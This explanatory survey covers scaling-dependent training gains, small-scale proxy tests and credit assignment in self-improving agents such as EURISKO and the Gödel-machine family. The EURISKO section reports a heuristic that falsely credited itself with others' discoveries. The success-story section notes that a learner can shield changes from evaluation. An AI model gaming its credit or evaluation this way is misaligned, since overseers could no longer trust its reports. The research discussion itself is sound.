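They compared AdamW and AdaGrad, which both scale each weight's update separately, with four matrix-based optimizers: SOAP, two simplified versions of Shampoo, and a version of Muon applied to every weight matrix. None of the four consistently improved on AdamW and AdaGrad. AdamW usually came closest to the teacher. SOAP often did almost as well, but took two to three times as long on the three smaller pairs. On the largest pair it took more than four times as long, so they stopped it after 561 updates.

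The curves over time showed no late advantage either. On the smallest student, AdaGrad and one version of Shampoo led AdamW after about one pass through the data, but both leads had disappeared by the end. On the 4-billion and 14-billion students, SOAP gradually approached AdamW but did not overtake it at any recorded step.

The curves might still have crossed in a longer run, although improvement was slowing by the end. The learning rate also stayed constant, and if the river-valley account applies to distillation, lowering it at the end could have revealed progress that these curves do not show. Ghita and Desai's result is therefore strong evidence against a benefit within their budget, but weaker evidence about other schedules. Someone can always respond to a negative result by proposing a longer test, so a claim of delayed value is testable only if it specifies when the benefit should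 appear.

The result also does not extend to every kind of training after pretraining. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon for fine-tuning. For 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning with Muon gave higher average scores on all four benchmarks. Results were mixed for models pretrained with AdamW on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. In tests on existing Llama and Qwen models, Muon had the higher average in five of six settings. Ghita and Desai did not vary the pretraining optimizer, so their experiments cannot show whether using different optimizers in the two stages put Muon at a disadvantage.

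## From small tests to large runs and later training stages

Developers can rarely afford to compare two procedures at the size of their largest training runs. They test a change on a small model, apply the change when training a much larger one, and then put that larger model through fine-tuning and other later stages. The change may become more or less useful at each step.

### A gain that depends on scale

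Papers often give a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as 1.4. One test at any size is enough to measure the gain if it is the same at every scale. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if the gain varies, a tester has to try many sizes to find out how it changes with compute.

Language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero. The reducible loss is the part above this floor. Suppose it falls as C^(−0.05) under an old procedure and as C^(−0.055) under a new one, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and the two procedures tie at 10^19 operations. To match the new procedure at compute C, the old one needs a larger or smaller amount C′ such that

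(C′/10^19)^(−0.05) = (C/10^19)^(−0.055)

This gives C′/10^19 = (C/10^19)^1.1, and dividing C′ by C gives

compute-equivalent gain = (C/10^19)^0.1

The table sets the reducible loss at the tie to 1.

| Operations | Reducible loss, old | Reducible loss, new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.259 | 1.288 | 0.63 |
| 10^18 | 1.122 | 1.135 | 0.79 |
| 10^19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 2.0 |
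| 10^25 | 0.501 | 0.468 | 4.0 |

At 10^18 operations the new procedure looks harmful, and a tester who drops it there gives up a fourfold saving at 10^25.

The differences in loss are small because loss falls slowly with compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about 40% of the compute. A slightly poor learning rate can therefore hide a real gain or create a false one. Errors in the exponent also affect the estimated gain. If the new procedure's exponent were 0.056 instead of 0.055, the gain at 10^25 would be 5.2 instead of 4.0.

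The gain also depends on which procedure's compute it is stated at. Some papers use the old procedure's compute instead of the new one's, which gives a gain of about 3.5 at 10^25 for the same two curves.

### Innovations that gained with scale

The main evidence on real innovations comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and found that most had improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the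 separate gains.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. As compute C increased, the Transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the curves imply a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. Although the Transformer is an architecture and not a learning procedure, a small test can underestimate the benefit of either in the same way.

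Their other large example does concern the learning procedure. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues took Chinchilla's loss formula as correct and derived the gain from switching between the two rules. Their formula gives these values:

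| Operations | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

A comparison at 10^19 operations would have shown no difference. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this helps explain why the correction came so late. The mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

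Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets, with 88% of it on a logarithmic scale coming from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. They also show that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline, using a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because its gain over them is always twofold.

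That constant gain of 2 came from the literature, and newer evidence suggests that the gain also grows with scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models rises as a power law in compute. For one design, they predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 operations. To check this, they used the same trillion tokens to train a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, for less than a seventh of the compute. This is only one pair of models, but it tests the prediction at the size where the benefit matters.

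### How far the small experiments reach

Gundlach and colleagues had no such check at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that their paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, since its LSTM runs stop below 10^17 operations. The dependence on scale might change over that range. In the Gundlach paper's own sensitivity analysis, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, moves the total gain from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

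The conclusion that gains depend on scale is more secure than the estimate of the total gain. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the smaller gain still comes from the switch to Transformers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also reject the assumption of a constant gain, but they suggest that algorithms may work better at large scale because developers were scaling up when they developed them. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might have looked for and found different improvements.

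Some changes to later training stages also seem to help only when the model is large. Epoch AI argues that training on human feedback, or training a model to reason step by step, would plausibly have been a waste of time on models the size of GPT-2, although both became important for much larger ones. Forethought suggests why this could happen with reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce successes the model sometimes has. If a small model solves a task once in a million attempts and a large one solves it once in ten, a thousand attempts will usually give the small model nothing to learn from and the large model about a hundred successes. Nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from such training changes with scale.

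### Gains that shrink

Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Matrix-based optimizers could be an example, since their speedup fell to 1.1x on the largest models in the previous section's comparison. But Qiu and colleagues think such declines more likely result from poorly chosen settings.

When a layer gets wider, each output sums more inputs, so the same change to every weight has a larger effect. A learning rate that suits a narrow model can therefore be too high for a wide one. Qiu and colleagues used μP, a method that adjusts the learning rate so that one step changes each layer's output by a similar amount at every width. The adjustment depends on the optimizer. Adam's learning rate should be inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Muon's should be proportional to the square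 root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, so it stays the same when both double.

With these rules, and with weight decay inversely proportional to width, three matrix-based optimizers (Muon, SOAP and Shampoo) kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the right scaling, the speedup quickly disappeared. Poor scaling may not fully explain the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues had predicted separate settings for each model size. On the largest model, however, they checked those predictions only for AdamW, so their settings for the other optimizers may have been less accurate.

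*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that the decline could also be real. Matrix-based optimizers even out large differences between directions in the gradient. Larger models may learn features that already reduce these differences, which would leave less for the optimizer to improve.

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, found that the advantage of their optimizer, ADANA, over AdamW can shrink or grow with model size, depending on a setting called κ. A test at one size could easily miss this difference. AdamW discounts old gradients at a constant rate, whereas ADANA discounts them more slowly as training goes on. It multiplies the accumulated momentum at step t by (1 + t)^(1−κ), so a higher κ reduces the influence of old gradients. As models grew, ADANA's advantage shrank with κ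 at 0.75 but increased with κ at 0.85, reaching a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4 among models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

Muon's advantage shrank in Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, contrary to Qiu and colleagues' results. Ferbach and colleagues used batches of about 65,000 tokens, and Muon tends to do better with larger batches. They also searched for learning rates only on models of up to about 660 million parameters and extrapolated the rates for the two largest models. It is therefore still unclear whether Muon's gain fades, and the answer may differ between training setups.

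### How automated searches deal with the gap

An automated search may try many thousands of candidates, so it needs especially small tests. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete learning algorithms from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. Each task was to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs apart using heavily compressed images. *AutoML-Zero* then tested the best programs on separate tasks and on the uncompressed images. The winner reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

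The search's results also depended on the test conditions. It tended to produce programs that added noise when the researchers gave each program very few training examples, and programs that decayed the learning rate when they made training short. Both are sensible under those conditions, but decay chosen in short runs is prone to short-horizon bias.

The search that discovered the optimizer Lion added a series of larger tests. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Starting from AdamW, they evolved programs on tasks that took less than 20 minutes on one TPU chip. The intended uses were up to 10,000 times larger or more. As a search went on, programs could keep improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks about 10 times larger, and took only those that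 beat the baseline on to tasks about 100 times larger. They then simplified the selected program into Lion, whose update is:

u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

new θ = θ − η(u + λθ)

new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The two β values control how quickly old gradients fade. Because Lion uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, u moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Lion also saves memory by storing one running average where AdamW stores two.

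In large tests, Lion raised the accuracy of image models on ImageNet by up to two percentage points and cut the compute for pretraining on a larger image collection by up to a factor of five. On language models, it performed about as well as Adam or better. Later comparisons have been less favorable. Wen and colleagues found that after careful tuning, all the optimizers that update each weight separately, including Lion, were about as fast as AdamW, with average speedups below 1.2 times. The staged tests therefore identified an optimizer that works at scale, but not necessarily one that beats a well-tuned alternative.

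*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent from Google DeepMind that also tests programs in stages. Language models propose changes to a program, and only programs that pass the easier tests go on to harder ones. In one project, the agent improved the way Google's chips divide up large matrix multiplications. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half. The new method made the operation 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%.

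This kind of improvement is much easier to confirm than a new optimizer. It makes the hardware perform a calculation faster without changing the learning rule, so the developers do not have to predict how a learning curve will continue. They can time the operation at full size without finishing a training run.

Karpathy's autoresearch agent, from the opening section, did change the learning procedure. Its short trial runs used a 12-layer language model. Together, the improvements cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. They therefore still worked at twice the depth, but matching GPT-2 is a very small task by current standards.

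| Search | Small test | Larger confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | compressed photographs, two classes | the same kind of task with uncompressed photographs |
| Lion | runs of under 20 minutes on one chip | tasks 10 and 100 times larger, then large image and language models |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication | half of the collected matrix shapes | the other half, then Gemini training |
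| Karpathy's autoresearch | five-minute runs, 12 layers | 24 layers, trained to match GPT-2 |

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at a range of sizes, up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the largest model. The ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes gave no better predictions for the same compute.

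Choosing at random between two datasets would be right half the time, so 80% is useful. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, and the small models would rank about 60 of them wrongly. The largest model was also less than seven times the size of the 150-million-parameter one, and the difference in size between that small model and a frontier model is far greater.

The choice of score also matters. A small model may get nearly every question on a hard benchmark wrong, which hides differences between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to the answers were more informative than accuracy. With these scores, small experiments correctly predicted more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the large model's compute.

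*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) criticizes the common practice of comparing datasets by training a small model on each with the same settings. The best settings depend on the data, and even a minor change to them can reverse the datasets' ranking. Developers normally retune the settings for the full-size run, so the small test should predict which dataset is best after tuning. The paper proposes training the small models with a much lower learning rate, and reports that the resulting rankings agree closely with those from larger, tuned models.

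Better settings do not help if the best dataset really changes with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. The filtered versions gave better results at low compute, but models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text. This reversal came earlier for larger models. A model with 15 million parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens by repeating the text many times, showed no sign that the unfiltered text would overtake four of the five filtered versions.

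Mohri and colleagues added documents with randomly shuffled words to the training data. This hurt the smallest model, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none.

Scarcity is an important part of the explanation. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times. A developer with plenty of good text may still benefit from filtering. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using no filter could become best at about 10^30 operations, roughly ten thousand times the 10^26 that Forethought gives for current training runs. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found that the best filter changed within a much smaller range for models trained on images and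 captions. The strictest filter was best and the loosest worst in short runs, but the order reversed when training was 20 times longer.

Small tests can also mislead developers about where to look for improvements. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025 at 10^19 operations. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while better recipes, which include architectures and optimizers, gave 3.7. According to the article, data quality may matter less for larger models, and some recipe changes help only at larger scale. Both effects would narrow the gap for frontier models, and might reverse it.

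### When better pretraining gives a worse finished model

A procedure can also give better results at the end of a full-size pretraining run and still give worse results after the next training stage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compared two versions of the language model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, an effect the paper calls catastrophic overtraining.

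Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change of any kind. Fine-tuning adds new behavior but also disturbs what the model has already learned. Suppose additional pretraining raises the pretrained model's score by one point but makes fine-tuning do three points more damage. The fine-tuned model then scores two points lower than it would have with less pretraining.

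The result comes from an extreme case, since 3 trillion tokens is about 150 times the Chinchilla amount for a model with a billion parameters. But developers often train small models far beyond the Chinchilla amount because small models are cheaper to run, and the Dwarkesh Podcast article says that frontier models may go up to 100 times beyond it. Testing overtraining at frontier scale would require fine-tuning large models from several points in the same run.

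The learning rate schedule can cause a similar reversal. The optimizer comparisons in the previous section found that a very low final learning rate is essential for a good pretraining loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that a constant learning rate gave better results after fine-tuning, even where decay had been better beforehand. Anyone comparing the schedules at the end of pretraining could therefore choose the wrong one.

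The paper attributes this to sharpness (the steepest curvature of the loss). Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hd². If decay leaves the model in a region with twice the curvature, the same movement during fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by twice as much.

Developers can catch some of these reversals by giving each pretrained candidate a small, fixed amount of fine-tuning before ranking it, as *No Second Run* did with its checkpoints. This test is still a proxy. A short fine-tuning run moves the weights less than a long one, so it may understate the damage, and reinforcement learning afterward could change the ranking again.

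## Credit for changes that make later changes possible

A longer run, a larger model or a round of fine-tuning can show how much a change to a learning procedure helps. But some changes never raise the score of the system that adopts them and help only by making later changes better. For example, a coding agent that starts keeping notes on its failed edits may solve no more tasks than before, but the notes can help it avoid the same mistakes when it later edits its own code.

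### Enabling value

A change has enabling value if it raises what later changes can achieve by more than it raises today's score. Let s(a) be the current score of system a, and V(a) the average score after a given number of further changes that start from a. If a change turns a into a′, then

enabling value = [V(a′) − V(a)] − [s(a′) − s(a)]

Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks with or without the notes. After ten more changes, the versions that started with the notes average 52% and the others average 44%, so the notes have an enabling value of 8 points. The value can also be negative. If a shortcut adds 5 points immediately, but later changes would bring the agent to 44% with or without it, the 5-point gain disappears and the shortcut's enabling value is −5 points.

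Enabling value is different from a benefit that arrives late in a single run. A tester who trains a model for long enough with procedure B from the opening section will see its benefit, but would see no benefit from the notes however long the agent ran on its tasks. The tester has to let the agent keep changing itself, then decide how much of a later gain to credit to an earlier change.

### The success-story algorithm

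In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm to assign this kind of credit. It is for a learner that changes itself during a single, continuous life and occasionally receives rewards. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a cycle with these steps:

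1. Before the learner changes part of its policy (the probabilities that determine its actions), it saves the old version of that part on a stack, a list whose newest entry comes off first.
2. At intervals, it runs a check. It computes the average reward per unit of time since the newest checkpoint, and the same average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of its life if there is none.
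3. If the average since the newest checkpoint is higher, all the changes stay. The learner adds a checkpoint that records the current time and total reward, and carries on.
4. Otherwise, it undoes every change since the newest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the next one down.

If R(t) is the total reward by time t, the surviving checkpoints t₁, t₂ and so on satisfy

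R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

A change therefore gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward that later changes produce. The time the learner spends learning also counts, so slow learning lowers the average.

Suppose the learner makes one change at t = 40, when its total reward is 15, and another at t = 70, when the total is 33. The table shows its average reward at two later checks.

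| Period | Check at t = 100, total reward 60 | Check at t = 150, total reward 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/150 = 0.533 |
| Since t = 40 | 45/60 = 0.75 | 65/110 = 0.591 |
| Since t = 70 | 27/30 = 0.90 | 47/80 = 0.588 |

At t = 100 the averages rise from the oldest period to the newest, so both changes stay. At t = 150 the average since t = 70 is slightly lower than the average since t = 40, so the learner undoes the newer change and keeps the older one. (The check at t = 100 also left a checkpoint, which the learner deletes first. It made no changes after that checkpoint, so it has nothing to restore.)

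Put more simply, the learner's average since a checkpoint must be higher than its average between the previous surviving checkpoint and that one. The learner averaged 18/30, or 0.60, from t = 40 to t = 70 and 0.588 since then, so the checkpoint at t = 70 fails. It averaged only 0.375 from the start to t = 40 and 0.591 since then, so the checkpoint at t = 40 passes.

### The 1997 experiments

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. It searched for short programs that led to a goal, and after each success it raised the probability of that program's instructions. The goals came in four sets, each with one more distant goal than the last. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the search with and without the success-story algorithm. In some runs the agent kept its probabilities when a new set began, and in others it reset them.

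| | Total steps without the algorithm | Total steps with it | Changes in place at the end, without | Changes in place at the end, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities kept | 1,820,000 | 873,000 | 996 | 63 |
| Probabilities reset | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 | 377 | 61 |

Keeping what the agent had learned from earlier goals made the whole series slower without the algorithm and faster with it. The biggest difference came when the agent first met the third set, which took 192,000 steps without the algorithm and 85,000 with it. By then, the agent had tuned its probabilities closely to the shortest program for the fifth goal. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of that tuning, which made it easier to find a program for the sixth goal. The tuning had helped with the fifth goal but had negative enabling value.

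These figures use each method's best learning rate, which the researchers chose on the same tasks. When the search used the algorithm, it worked at every learning rate they tried, but without the algorithm it failed on many goals at high rates.

A second experiment gave the learner more control over its own learning. Its policy could select instructions that changed the policy itself, including the probability of making further changes. The tasks began with computing x + y and gradually progressed to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the last function almost perfectly. About 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes it had made were still in place.

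Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The gradual increase in difficulty also helped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the success-story algorithm. The final program is two subtractions followed by three squarings, so from x + y − z onward each task needed one more operation than the last.

### Luck, changing tasks and coincidence

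The rule uses only one history, so luck can affect which changes it keeps. In the worked example, a total reward of 82 instead of 80 at t = 150 would have saved the newer change. Luck can also keep a useless change in place for a long time. Suppose reward arrives randomly at an average rate of 0.50, whatever the learner does, and an unlucky start brings only 45 by t = 100. If the learner makes a useless change then, the average after the change will tend toward 0.50, while the average before it stays at 0.45.

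The learner can reduce the effect of luck by waiting longer between checks. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, says that the algorithm automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. But a learner that controls the timing of its checks can also shield its changes from evaluation for a while.

The rule can also give wrong results when the environment changes. Suppose a change doubles the reward that a learner can earn, but the tasks become four times harder at the same moment. The learner's reward rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the rule undoes the change, even though the rate would have fallen to 0.1 without it. If the tasks become easier, the rule can keep a useless change. The 1997 paper describes a related limit, in which reward keeps falling whatever the learner does and the learner can satisfy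 the rule only by keeping no changes.

The rule can also credit a change that merely came before a good one. Suppose a learner earns a reward of 0.3 per step until t = 40, when a harmful change cuts this to 0.2. At t = 50, an unrelated change raises it to 0.9. By t = 100 the total reward is 59, and the average per step is 0.59 since the start, 0.78 since t = 40 and 0.90 since t = 50. The averages rise with each later starting point, so both changes stay. A check at t = 50, before the second change, would have caught the harmful one. After that, the learner can't remove the harmful change without first removing the good one, because it undoes changes starting with the newest.

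The rewards would look the same if the change at t = 40 had made the good change possible. To distinguish enabling value from coincidence, someone would have to return to t = 40 and run the learner from there many times with the change and many times without it. A learner with a single life cannot do this, but researchers can copy a software agent and restart it.

### EURISKO and the self-crediting heuristic

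The success-story algorithm uses only times and rewards, so it needs no record of which change produced which discovery. EURISKO, a program conceived by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in 1976, kept such records. It used heuristics (rules of thumb for finding new ideas) to explore subjects such as number theory and the design of fleets for a war game, and it also looked for better heuristics. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982.

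The program EURISKO (Lenat, 1983) stored every concept as a record with named slots. In the record for a weapon called the energy gun, a slot named Worth held the weapon's usefulness in battle. Its value fell from 500 to 100 after simulations showed that armor could make ships immune to the gun. Another slot, MyWorth, held the record's usefulness to EURISKO itself, including how many fruitful modifications had come from it, so it was partly an early measure of enabling value. MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 when attempts to derive new ideas from the energy gun failed.

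A concept in EURISKO had a slot named MyCreator, which held the name of whoever or whatever had made it. At first the slot always contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more of these slots named a heuristic instead, George Johnson reports in an article on EURISKO. The heuristics were records too, and other heuristics could edit them, so the program could also rewrite the evidence for its own credit.

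According to an Alignment Forum entry by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, one EURISKO heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would cause the program to use it more often. The account is secondhand, but it fits the design in Lenat's article, where heuristics could change other heuristics and the program favored rules with higher Worth, other things being equal.

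The tournament wins showed that the fleets were good, but not which heuristics deserved the credit. Ren and colleagues relay Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. The program had no reliable way to assign credit by itself.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In theory, a system could calculate the future value of a change before making it. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a design. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after it proves that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. The proof takes later rewrites into account, so it includes the value of making them possible. Finding such proofs is impractical for real agents, and current systems rely on tests instead.

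*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a system of this kind, which starts from one coding agent. In each round it chooses a parent from an archive of agents, the parent edits its own code to produce a child, and the child takes a coding test. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, as are agents with fewer children. The archive keeps weak agents available as parents in case their descendants might score higher.

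The paper assumes that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself, since modifying itself is a coding task. This is plausible, but a good programmer may still choose the wrong things to change.

### Metaproductivity in the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, examine this assumption. They compare an agent's own score with its metaproductivity, the quality of its descendants. Their main version of this measure concerns a clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

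metaproductivity of a = the expected value of max U(a′)

Here U is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and the maximum is taken over a and all the descendants it will have when the search ends. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the exact value of this quantity could act as a Gödel machine under simplifying assumptions, including that only the final agent's score matters and that every self-modification uses the same amount of the budget.

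Nobody knows an agent's future descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates metaproductivity from those that already exist. It adds up all the test results in the clade:

estimate = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent P passed 5 of 10 tasks and its two children passed 2 and 3 of 10. Agent Q passed 4 of 10, and its children passed 6 and 8. Although P scored higher than Q, the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose Q as the next parent, because Q's clade (Q and its descendants) passed 18 of 30 tasks and P's passed 10.

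The search program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near the agent's estimate, then selects the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there are fewer test results, so uncertain clades get some chances early on. The choice becomes less random as the budget runs out. The program stores the family tree and the test counts itself, so, unlike in EURISKO, credit does not depend on what agents write about their own achievements.

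The machine also decides whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. With the settings in the paper, the number of agents grows roughly as the number of tests to the power 0.6, so after 800 tests there are about 55 agents, each tested fewer than 15 times on average. With so few tests, each agent's own score is very uncertain, so pooling the results is useful.

### Does the current score predict the descendants?

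Wang and colleagues compared their estimate with the scores used to choose parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and in SICA, which always modifies the best agent so far. After each system finished its search, they found, for each agent, the highest success rate among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and calculated how well the system's score or estimate correlated with that rate.

For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the researchers also left out the whole branch that contained the best descendant, so that the estimate would not already include the result it was meant to predict. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, and Polyglot, a set of coding tasks. The weighted figures count agents with more test results more heavily.

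| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Results of descendants, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.444 means that the current score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best descendant's score. The results of other descendants were a better predictor in every column.

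Part of this gap may have causes other than enabling value. If an agent passes half of its first ten tasks, its own score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and pooling the results of many relatives reduces this noise. Each row also comes from different agents, since every system produced its own tree. An agent often shares its best descendant with its parent and grandparent, so the data points are not independent.

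Wang and colleagues also compared the agents that the three systems produced. Each system started from the same agent and was limited to 800 tests.

| | Starting agent | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | – | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
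| Processor hours, Polyglot | – | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine did best on both, but its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks out of 60, and the paper gives no error range. The systems also differ in ways other than how they assign credit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop testing a weak agent after a few tasks, and it runs tests and modifications in parallel, which explains much of the time saved.

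A larger run with 8,000 tests produced an agent that solved 61.4% of the full 500-task benchmark, up from 53.2%. The gain carried over to 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, where the agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent. It did about as well as SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, which solved 39.6% with the same language model.

### Hyperagents

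In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent gets its instructions on what to improve from a fixed program that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this program editable as well. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which solves problems, with an improver, which edits both the task agent and itself. The underlying language model stays the same throughout.

Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot. The table gives the median held-out score over five runs.

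| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Holding the improver fixed or removing the archive significantly reduced both scores, as expected if changes that make later changes possible were important. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On coding tasks, where coding skill and self-modification overlap, hyperagents improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

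Some edits resemble the notes in the opening example. One hyperagent added a tracker that recorded every generation's score. Another edit created a memory, where one entry recorded that paper-review accuracy had fallen from 61% in generation 64 to 52% in generation 66 because an earlier correction had gone too far. Both tools could help the improver decide what to change next, although neither reviews papers.

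To measure this ability, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k. An improver starts from a given task agent and may produce up to k new ones, while the improver itself stays fixed. Then

improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

A separate validation set determines which new agent counts as the best. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the chosen one scores 0.35 after 50 attempts, improvement@50 is 0.15.

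The researchers applied improvers from the paper-review and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. They also transferred the task agents separately.

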